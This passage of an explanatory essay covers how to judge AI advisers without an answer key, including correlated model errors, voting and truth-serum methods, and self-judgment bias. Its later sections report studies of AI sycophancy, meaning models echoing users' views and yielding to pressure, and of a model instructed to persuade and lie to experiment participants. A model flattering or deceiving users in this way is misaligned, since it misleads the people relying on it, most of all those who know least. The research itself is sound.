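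In law and medicine, these correlations can make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on real patients' cases. On 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed treatment without surgery. The benchmark collects unusual cases on which such systems fail, so ordinary questions should produce far fewer shared errors, but patients most need a second opinion in the unusual cases.

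### When agreement tracks accuracy

Agreement can still be very good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. On 530 mathematics problems, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. On 198 hard science questions, they were marked as doing so six times, but two of those answers were right and the automatic marking had rejected their format. In the other four cases, the models had all made the same mistake for the same reason. In one, they gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. Independent mistakes rarely coincide on problems like these, as with repeated answers in arithmetic.

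Two studies from October 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how far to trust agreement between models on less clear-cut tasks. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, asked three models to infer people's race, religious sect or caste from their names, and checked the answers against records of the true group. Across eight settings, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.98, where 1 would mean that both ranked the settings identically. The settings ranged from US elected officials, where agreement was 90% and accuracy was 86%, to village council heads in Rajasthan, where agreement was 31% and accuracy was 35%.

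Agreement between the models ranked the tasks by accuracy almost perfectly, but it was a poor guide to how accurate the models were, and was higher than their accuracy in six of the eight settings. When the models classified Florida voters into four racial groups, they agreed 86% of the time and were right 75% of the time. Someone who assumed that their errors were independent and spread evenly across the groups would have inferred from this agreement that they were right 93% of the time.

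Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, asked three models, in three different ways, to classify 300 YouTube comments about emigration from Nepal, for instance by whether the writer was for or against it. Three native speakers classified the same comments, and their majority view served as the answer key. The table shows agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the score of the models' majority vote against the answer key, where 1 is also perfect.

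| How the models received the comments | Agreement among models | Score against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| In batches, with every comment needing a label | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| One at a time, with every comment needing a label | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One at a time, with "no stance" allowed | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Agreement among the native speakers was 0.55, lower than among the models in the middle row. The models still scored badly because the native speakers judged that 39% of the comments expressed no stance on migration, and the instructions didn't allow the models to give that answer. When Nyachhyon and colleagues added that option, the models' agreement fell slightly and their score rose by almost half. The forced labels had been mostly right on comments that did express a stance.

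The two results are compatible because the errors had different causes. A name may carry little information about caste, and models that lack information will often guess differently, so their disagreement shows that the question is hard. The instruction to label every comment pushed all three models towards the same kind of error, regardless of the information they had. A patient can accidentally do the same by asking three assistants whether tiredness comes from the drug or from the high blood pressure. All three may choose the drug when the real cause is anaemia. Asking an open question, or allowing "neither", removes that source of false agreement, but the assistants can still agree on a wrong fact that all three have learned.

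### Detecting copies

If some advisers copy from others, one remedy is to identify the copies and give them less weight. *Mining Collective Intelligence in Diverse Groups* (Qi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2013) applies this to 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books, often wrongly. The method groups shops that tend to make the same claims and estimates reliability for each group as a whole. In a worked example, 15 independent shops outweigh 20 shops from a single group.

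The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting found the right authors for 71% of them, an earlier method that accounted for copying found 87%, and the researchers' own method found 95%. One of the groups they identified contained seven shops, each with an accuracy between 30% and 48%.

Lists of authors suit this approach because there are many ways to get them wrong. Suppose two independent shops each list the wrong authors for 10% of books, and each error could take ten equally likely forms. They would have the same wrong entry for about one book in 1,000, so a dozen shared errors in 1,000 books would strongly suggest copying. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two independent shops with the same error rate would share errors on one question in 100 by chance, and it would take much more data to notice copying.

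The method also has to infer which of the shared claims are errors, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of the twins. If most shops copied the same wrong list, that list could look correct. The results also depended on how much copying the method was set to expect, and accuracy was much lower when this setting put every shop into one group. A patient could sensibly count two assistants that nearly always agree as one, but two excellent assistants would also nearly always agree.

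### Modelling shared errors

Language models can also share errors without copying from each other, so another remedy is to account for the correlations in the statistical model that combines their answers. The evidence for this is mixed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that CARE, an existing method of this kind, reduces errors in the combined judgments by up to 25%. But in the paper's own tests, established ways of combining answers could not make up for what the panel lost through correlated errors. Allowing for lures didn't help Rozza and colleagues' jury either.

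Ai and colleagues tested their methods on shared errors, using four fairly strong models from different families. They selected 13,886 multiple-choice questions on which at least two of the four had chosen the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of these questions. Weighting the models by their accuracy, estimated without an answer key, raised this to 24.8%. The weighted vote was still wrong on about three-quarters of the questions, and no weighting can recover a right answer that none of the models gave.

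### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong while a knowledgeable minority is right. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find such minorities in a 2017 paper in *Nature*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

A well-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's largest and most famous city. They expect most others to agree with them. People who know the right answer also expect many to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. The actual share of yeses is therefore smaller than predicted, which makes the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

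The method doesn't depend on the minority always being right. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and that 65% would say so even if it weren't. Each person starts by giving the two possibilities equal chances, then uses Bayes' rule to update on their own inclination.

| | Chance that Philadelphia is the capital | Predicted share of yeses |
|---|---|---|
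| People who say yes | 58% | 80% |
| People who say no | 22% | 71% |

Each person's prediction is an average of 90% and 65%, weighted by their belief, so it falls between the two. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share of yeses is 65%, below everyone's prediction. If Philadelphia had been the capital, the share would have been 90%, above everyone's prediction. In both cases, the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted.

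This proof assumes a large crowd whose members agree on how people would answer in each case. It also assumes that an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false. If a misconception is so widespread that 90% of people would say yes whatever the truth, everyone will predict 90%, and the result will match the prediction whether or not yes is correct. The same problem arises when three assistants have all learned the same outdated dosing rule.

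Ai and colleagues tried the "surprisingly popular" rule on language models and found that it did worse than a simple majority vote. In a simulation with four advisers who were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, the majority was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 80%. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule relies on in human crowds.

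Their test also put the rule at a disadvantage in two ways. The simulated advisers made independent errors, so there was no shared misconception for the rule to correct. And the researchers calculated predictions of the others' answers from how often the advisers had agreed on all the questions, instead of asking anyone to make them. Predictions calculated this way can't reflect the knowledge that people tend to get a particular question wrong. An assistant might well have that knowledge, since people often write about common misconceptions.

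Ai and colleagues then proposed an "inverse" rule, which compares each answer's popularity with what the other advisers would have predicted if they had answered differently. In one of their examples, two advisers are always right and two toss coins. When both coins give the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The original rule chooses the wrong answer because the two good advisers' agreement was predictable. The inverse rule rewards predictable agreement, so it chooses the right answer. With the four strong models, it raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.0% on a broad knowledge test, and from 85.2% to 85.8% at predicting which women would drop out of a phone-based maternal health programme.

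But the twins' agreement is also perfectly predictable. When the 90% accurate assistant disagrees with them, the original rule produces a tie, while the inverse rule picks the twins' answer. The inverse rule therefore works well when agreement comes from knowledge but not when it comes from shared mistakes, and the answers alone don't show which it is.

### Rewarding honest reports

Related methods aim to make people report honestly when nobody can check their answers. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, pays people according to how surprisingly common their answer turns out to be:

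score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. In the Philadelphia example, answering "no" scores about 0.41 and answering "yes" scores about -0.16.

People have to answer before they know these results. Someone who thinks there is a 58% chance that Philadelphia is the capital can expect to earn about 0.01 by saying yes and to lose about 0.27 by saying no. That person does best by answering honestly, even though the answer is wrong. The truth serum gives people a reason to say what they believe, provided that others are honest too, but it doesn't make their beliefs accurate.

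Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each person according to how well their report predicts somebody else's. Its main weakness is that people can score well by all giving the same answer to every question. Later versions prevent this by using many questions. They reward two people for agreeing on the same question and subtract the rate at which their answers match on different questions. Two people who always say yes then earn nothing, because their answers match just as often on different questions.

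This correction doesn't work against shared mistakes. The twins' answers match 100% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 50 points from each other. Each twin earns only 16 points when paired with the 90% accurate assistant (66 − 50). Averaged over both pairings, each twin scores 33 points and the best assistant scores 16. Such a score can affect an assistant only if its developer uses it in training, and training these three assistants on it would reward the best one for becoming more like the twins.

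## Can your own judgment serve as the measure of the adviser?

A patient with only one assistant can use their own judgment as a second source of answers. Suppose the patient writes down a yes or a no to each question before asking the assistant, then counts how often the two answers match. The match rate on a single set of questions isn't enough to work out both the patient's accuracy and the assistant's, but a patient who already knew how often their own guesses were right could use it to work out how often the assistant was.

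Let a be the patient's accuracy and b the assistant's. If their errors are independent, their rate of agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), just as for two assistants. Solving this for the assistant's accuracy gives

b = (agreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

Suppose the patient is right 60% of the time. Agreement on 56% of the questions then implies that the assistant is 80% accurate, and agreement on 58% implies 90%. The divisor, 2a − 1, is only 0.2, so any difference in agreement becomes five times as large in the estimated accuracy.

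The same happens to chance variation. With 100 questions, the agreement rate has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of about five points, which becomes about 25 points in the estimate of the assistant's accuracy. An assistant that is 80% accurate could easily come out at 55% or 105%. Reducing the estimate's standard error to five points would take about 2,500 questions. A pharmacist who was right 90% of the time could do nearly as well with 100, but would need the assistant much less. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would learn nothing about the assistant's accuracy, however many questions they used.

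### Misjudging yourself

The patient seldom knows their own accuracy, for the same reason they don't know the assistant's. Suppose again that the patient is 60% accurate and the assistant 80%, so they agree on 56% of the questions. The patient's estimate of the assistant's accuracy then depends on how accurate they think they are themselves.

| Patient's estimate of their own accuracy | Resulting estimate of the assistant's |
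|---|---|
| 56% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 56% |

Overconfident people underrate a good assistant because they blame it for disagreements that were their own mistakes, while underconfident people overrate it. Below 56%, the formula gives the assistant an accuracy of more than 100%, which at least shows that something is wrong.

Shared mistakes are an even bigger problem. The patient and the assistant may share the same mistaken popular beliefs about drugs. In this example, they would both be wrong on 8% of the questions if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 10%, agreement rises to 60% and the assistant appears perfect.

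### A yardstick that leans

People often share a source's mistakes because they share its leanings. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models how this affects trust. In the model, a person considers a long series of questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learns the true answers. For each question, the person forms a view from reasoning or experience and also sees a source's report. The source and the person's own reasoning may each follow the truth, a party line or some mixture of the two, but the person is certain that their own reasoning has no political bias.

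Their examples are political, but the "line" could equally be that of enthusiasts for herbal medicine, and the questions could be about how well various remedies work. The model measures accuracy as a correlation with the truth and bias as a correlation with the line, which is itself unrelated to the truth. The correlation between the person's views and a source's reports is then

own accuracy × source's accuracy + own bias × source's bias

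A person who takes their own bias to be zero will attribute all of this correlation to accuracy. Dividing by their own accuracy, they arrive at

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

The last term is large when the person's own accuracy is low, which is when they most need advice. Suppose a patient's views have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.15 with the herbal line. This bias accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the patient's views. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.8 gets a trust of 0.8, as it should. But a source with an accuracy of 0.5 and a herbal bias of 0.5 gets 0.875, and an equally accurate source with the opposite bias gets 0.125.

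The effect takes a lot of data to appear. The patient's views have a correlation of 0.16 with the neutral source and 0.175 with the herbal one, a difference too small for the patient to detect after comparing answers on 100 questions. At that stage, which source seemed better would depend largely on chance. In the long run it would depend mainly on bias, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias.

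### How overconfidence grows

Now suppose the patient finds three better sources, none of which makes random errors. One is neutral and perfectly accurate. The other two have an accuracy of 0.8 and a bias of 0.6, one in favor of herbal remedies and one against them. The formula gives the pro-herbal source a trust of 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Someone who thought they might be biased could take this as a warning. The person in the model has ruled out bias, so they must conclude that their own reasoning is more accurate than they had thought. If they raise their estimate of its accuracy only as far as necessary, from 0.2 to 0.25, they end up trusting the sources as follows.

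| Source | True accuracy | Trust of someone who leans herbal | Trust of someone who leans the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Herbal | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Anti-herbal | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Each person now has complete faith in a source that shares their bias, and trusts it more than a source that is never wrong.

Reading more widely may not help. Someone who follows only one source may choose a neutral one because the partisan ones are too extreme even for them. Someone who reads every source can weight some more heavily than others, and the mix that seems most accurate to them will share their own leaning. Gentzkow and colleagues compare these two habits in a market with one neutral source and two opposed partisan ones, none of which makes random errors. Reading all three increases disagreement between readers on opposite sides when their own leanings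 are slight relative to the partisan sources', but reduces it when their leanings are stronger.

The main results on trust assume that people are certain of their own neutrality, but they also hold for people who believe they have some small, fixed bias. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because Gentzkow and colleagues show that a person with no yardstick they believe to be unbiased could never rule out that a source was always right, always wrong or unrelated to the truth. This is the same identification problem as in the list of yeses and noes.

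### When the damage is smaller

Judging an adviser against a faulty standard doesn't always magnify the standard's error. *Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) models a biased source as one that shifts every report by a fixed amount. The reader is wrong about the bias of some familiar source, which can be their own judgment. Suppose a patient overestimates how common side effects are by ten percentage points but believes their guesses are right on average. The patient will conclude that a neutral source understates side effects by up to ten points. They will make the same error about every unfamiliar source, so consulting more of them won't reduce it. But the error never exceeds the one in the patient's own judgment, because the patient carries over a fixed shift without dividing it by a small number.

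Trusting sources that fit one's expectations can also be sensible, because accurate reports cluster more closely around the truth than inaccurate ones. If a patient has some idea that the daily dose of a drug is about 10 mg, a source that says 12 mg is more likely to be good than one that says 400 mg. *Optimal Echo Chambers* (Martinez and Tenev, 2020) proves that people who don't know which sources are good can form more accurate beliefs by paying more attention to reports near their own expectations. The proof assumes that errors in the reports are unrelated to errors in the person's expectation, so it doesn't cover a source that shares the person's bias.

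### Lasting disagreement without bias

Two people may also disagree permanently without either being biased. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, they differ only in their initial beliefs, including what they expect the evidence to look like. Suppose they read the same long series of studies on whether a supplement works. Beforehand, the first person gives it a one-in-three chance of working and the second a two-in-three chance. The first expects very close to 80% of the studies to reach the right conclusion, and the second very close to 75%. Both allow a tiny chance that the studies reveal nothing.

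If 80% of the studies are positive, the first person becomes almost certain that the supplement works. The second finds that figure so surprising that they decide the studies are uninformative, and they still put the chance that it works at two in three. If 75% are positive, the second becomes almost certain that it works, and the first stays at one in three. Before reading any studies, each person was nearly sure that they themselves would learn the truth and that the other would not.

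In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, by contrast, the two camps can start with identical beliefs and still come to disagree about one new question after another, because their biased reasoning has taught them to trust different sources. More studies wouldn't settle either disagreement. The readers of the supplement studies need to know how such studies relate to the truth, and the two camps need an unbiased standard for judging their sources.

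### An assistant that echoes you

Unlike a newspaper, which can share the leanings of only some of its readers, an AI assistant can adopt those of each user. This sycophancy adds errors to the assistant's answers and also makes the user's own judgment unreliable as a measure of them, because the assistant's answers partly repeat the user's own.

Suppose the patient is 60% accurate and tells the assistant their opinion each time. The assistant repeats that opinion on 20% of the questions. On the rest, it is 70% accurate and its errors are independent of the patient's. The two agree on 20% + 80% × 0.54, or about 63%, of the questions. From this agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 116% for the assistant. Its true accuracy is 68%, slightly below the 70% it would have reached by ignoring the patient.

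Each percentage point of echoing adds about 2.3 points to the estimate and lowers the true accuracy by a tenth of a point. Echoing on 13% of the questions makes this assistant look perfect. A patient who saw an estimate of 116% and didn't suspect echoing might conclude that their own guesses were more than 60% accurate, as people do in Gentzkow and colleagues' model.

| User's accuracy | Agreement | Estimated accuracy of the assistant | True accuracy |
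|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 116% | 68% |
| 75% | 68% | 86% | 71% |
| 90% | 73% | 79% | 74% |

The same amount of echoing barely misleads an expert. It most misleads the people who know least about the subject.

### How much assistants echo

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the kind of question. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on matters of opinion in philosophy, politics and language-processing research. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about half of the time. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed 72% to 80% of the time. That is the rate expected if it repeated the user's view on 43% to 60% of the questions and ignored it on the rest.

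On factual questions, the model gave way much less. When a user suggested a wrong answer, it wrongly changed its own in 3% to 10% of cases, depending on how agreeable its instructions told it to be. If an assistant that is right 70% of the time echoed the patient's answer in even 5% of cases, the patient who is right 60% of the time would raise their estimate of its accuracy to about 82%. Persistent users had much more effect. After repeated challenges, the model scored 60% on a test of common misconceptions, but 82% when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement. The instructions made almost no difference to its score on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the gap came from giving way to users.

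People who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version rated their trust in it at 3.7 out of 5 on average, against 4.3 for the default. The agreement formula would predict lower trust, but Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's manner as well as how often it agreed, so its tone may have caused the difference.

Newer tests confirm that the problem affects more than one model. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a preferred answer. The models tended to give way unless told to prioritise accuracy. The researchers chose the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so their results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

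A patient who knew the echo rate could correct for it, but there is no single rate to use. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports earlier research finding that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes how much sycophancy a test finds. Without a known rate, the patient has one equation and two unknowns. Withholding their own answer would remove the echo, but not the mistakes that the patient and the assistant share for other reasons.

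Some deference to the user is also justified, because the user's opinion is evidence. An assistant that only just favours yes should switch to no if a user who is right 60% of the time says no. *BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from justified updating by comparing how a model's stated probabilities change when a prompt attributes a belief to the user with how they change when it attributes the same belief to a third party. But even justified deference is a problem for the patient's purposes, because although it makes the assistant more accurate, it raises agreement by more than the gain in accuracy warrants.

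### Does it help to know about the flattery?

A patient might hope to learn the echo rate while using the assistant, by updating beliefs about the facts and about the assistant's sycophancy together. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user who starts undecided between two hypotheses states an opinion in each of 100 rounds, and a chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. An impartial reply is a true fact picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, true or not. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

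When the user assumed every reply was impartial, this happened more often the more sycophantic the chatbot was, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls such updating circular, because the user treats evidence chosen to fit a belief as independent support for it.

A second user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. This user went wrong much less often than the first, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the flattery was easy to spot. It was harder to spot when the chatbot could report only true facts and chose the ones that suited the user, and this misled the second user more than invented evidence did.

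The informed user's risk was small in absolute terms. If someone starts out undecided, understands how the chatbot works and has a realistic idea of how often such chatbots flatter, Bayesian reasoning guarantees that they will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. Few real users understand a chatbot that well, so the simulation is probably better evidence of the value of expecting flattery than of how safe people are.

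Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet on average the conversations moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, and made their answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one, probably because the model still raised considerations they had missed. A deliberately more sycophantic version moved people away from their leanings less. An assistant can therefore improve a person's decisions even if it agrees with them too often for its agreement to show how accurate it is.

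## How well do people judge advisers without feedback?

People form an impression of an adviser's accuracy as they hear its answers, and hardly anyone uses a formula. Psychologists have measured how closely this impression matches the adviser's real accuracy. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, hears an adviser's opinion and then answers again. Experimenters measure reliance by how far the second answer moves towards the advice, and trust by asking participants to rate the adviser. Because the experimenters know the correct answers, they can reveal them to some participants after each round but not others.

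### An assistant with orders to persuade

Jones and colleagues ran four such experiments with AI assistants. Each participant first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls.) The participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

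The researchers gave the model an answer to defend in each conversation. In the first four conversations, the answer was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the model argued against the participant's answer in every group, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the model's answer.

| | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
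|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, on the participant's least certain answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, same kind of question | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, on a correct answer the participant was sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, same kind of question | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to discount the bad assistant, though not completely. In Experiment 1, 61% of people who had just seen it proved wrong four times in a row still switched to its answer on the last question. They were so unsure of that question that about 40% might have switched by chance, but 61% is clearly higher.

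Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so in Experiment 3 people were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. The pattern was the same. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong.

Experiment 3 also shows that trust an assistant has earned can be dangerous. In the last conversation, participants were on average 95% sure of their answer, which was correct, but an assistant with four confirmed successes persuaded 67% of them to change it.

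In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on AI assistants from the first conversation, and without feedback their reliance mostly stayed level. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained. But in Experiment 3, the assistant that was always right persuaded 67% of people with feedback and only 38% without it, which suggests that feedback can also build trust, at least on questions where people start out sure of themselves.

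Much of the assistant's influence came from the conversation itself. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer, with no argument. These messages changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. People learned to tell good one-line messages from bad ones only when they received feedback.

These results come from unusual conditions. Unlike an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake, the model was instructed to win the participant over, build rapport and lie if that helped. The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one US university. They earned nothing for correct answers and talked to the assistant for about a minute at a time, though on-screen instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong.

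### Machines against people

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The 263 people who received advice were US adults recruited online. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

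A good record also made more difference for the AI than for human advisers. By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the answer they had to defend, so this result doesn't show that people would trust an AI over a doctor. Even when they had the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of their conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall, compared with 5% for the AI. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. People weren't told which kind of adviser they had, and those with a human adviser were about as likely to be persuaded whether they thought it was a person or a machine. The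 quality of the arguments therefore seems a better explanation than a general preference for machines.

### Doubting a claim but not its source

The participants who received no feedback could detect some of the assistant's errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disputed an answer they felt sure of, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the correct answer and 48% of the time if it was arguing for an incorrect one. But people who had resisted several false arguments relied on the assistant just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

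Trust ratings showed some differences between advisers that reliance did not. In Experiment 2, participants rated how often the adviser had said something wrong, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, and 4.0 for both the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. In Experiment 3, people without feedback judged the always-wrong assistant more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it erred didn't reflect its record.

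Even with feedback, a low rating didn't always stop people from following the advice. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded 61% of them. They also rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for its wrong advice, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

### Learning from agreement

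Earlier experiments gave more hopeful results. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed people two boxes of about 200 dots each for less than a fifth of a second and asked which held more. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard a virtual adviser's opinion in a recorded voice, and then answered again. The program adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

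In the first experiment, two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their errors were independent of the participant's. The more accurate advisers had more influence, even on people who received no feedback. Those people also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy, but the difference could have been due to chance. With only 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback.

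Pescetelli and Yeung think people manage this by using their own confidence in place of feedback. As in the ten-claim example, a disagreement counts heavily against the adviser when the person is sure of their answer, and hardly at all when they are nearly guessing.

Weighting agreements by confidence works better than counting them because agreement distinguishes more accurate advisers from less accurate ones best on answers the person is likely to get right. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with the 60% accurate one on 54%, a gap of eight points that is hard to notice. The gap is 16 points (74% against 58%) on answers that the person gets right 90% of the time, but only two points on answers that are right 55% of the time. A model that weighted agreement by confidence fitted participants' revised answers slightly better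 than one that only counted agreements.

The same reasoning applies to single claims. Collins and colleagues found that a surprising claim lowers trust in its source. In effect, participants trusted the source less because it disagreed with something they felt sure of.

### Advisers who share your errors

Confidence-weighted agreement is misleading when the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the person judging it. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by making the advice depend on whether the participant was right. One adviser agreed with 79% of the participant's correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones. It agreed 80% of the time overall but was only 60% accurate, and its agreement was no evidence that the participant was right. Another agreed with 79% of the correct answers but 17% of the wrong ones, so it was 80% accurate although it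 agreed only 60% of the time.

Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and the ratings showed no sign of depending on the advisers' accuracy. Accuracy had a small effect on people's revised answers, but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, yet people still preferred the advisers who agreed with them.

A third experiment used three advisers with the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. When a participant's answer was correct, one adviser agreed more often if the participant was confident, another agreed more often if the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often in both cases. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser that agreed more when they were confident, though its lead was clear only over the one that agreed equally often. With feedback,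 they rated that adviser lowest and the one that agreed more when they were unsure highest. The adviser they rated highest with feedback was also the most useful, because agreement helps most when a person might otherwise abandon a correct answer.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated two groups of equally accurate agents with opposite leanings. When the agents received little feedback and the evidence was weak, each group came to trust its own members more than the other group's. Frequent feedback largely prevented the split.

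### Agreement with a machine

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same preference for agreement when the adviser was a machine-learning model. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly given the same answer to each. The majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six.

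Each person worked with one of three models and received no feedback. The models matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but all three were 70% accurate. The low-agreement model, for example, contradicted the majority on six of the cases it got right and all six it got wrong.

The models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. People who had seen the most agreement followed this advice more often than those who had seen the least, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also rated their model as more accurate, competent and understandable. The effect on reliance was modest, but the models' accuracy could not explain it.

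Telling people the model's overall accuracy largely removed the effect of earlier agreement. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. Reliance then depended on this figure, and Lu and Yin no longer found that earlier agreement increased reliance. People relied slightly less on an 80% accurate model if it had often agreed with them than if it had often disagreed, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who have disagreed with a model and then learn that it was usually right may start to doubt their own judgment.

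A third experiment supports the idea that people judge themselves and the model together. People tended to rate the model higher and themselves lower when it disagreed with them on cases where they felt unsure than when it disagreed on cases where they felt confident. Disagreement on cases where people felt confident reduced their reliance on the model only when they had also felt confident on the cases where it agreed with them.

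### Agreement inside one system

An AI system can also appear to agree with itself. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI model had judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the judgment based on both, and half also saw the other two.

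The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts matched, so a match did not indicate whether the advice was correct. The table shows the results when people could see the partial verdicts.

| | Combined verdict only | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial verdicts agreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
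| Overruled wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Partial verdicts disagreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People were more willing to follow the advice when they could see that the partial verdicts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree had almost no effect. On the cars where the verdicts agreed, people's decisions still became about four percentage points more accurate, because the AI was right much more often than wrong. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made their decisions worse.

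Participants had no chance to learn that agreement between the two partial verdicts was uninformative, and in many real systems such agreement is informative. But both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that when two sources rely on each other and agree, people count this as if the sources had reached the same view separately. They do so even when someone has warned them not to.

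### When the feedback is itself unreliable

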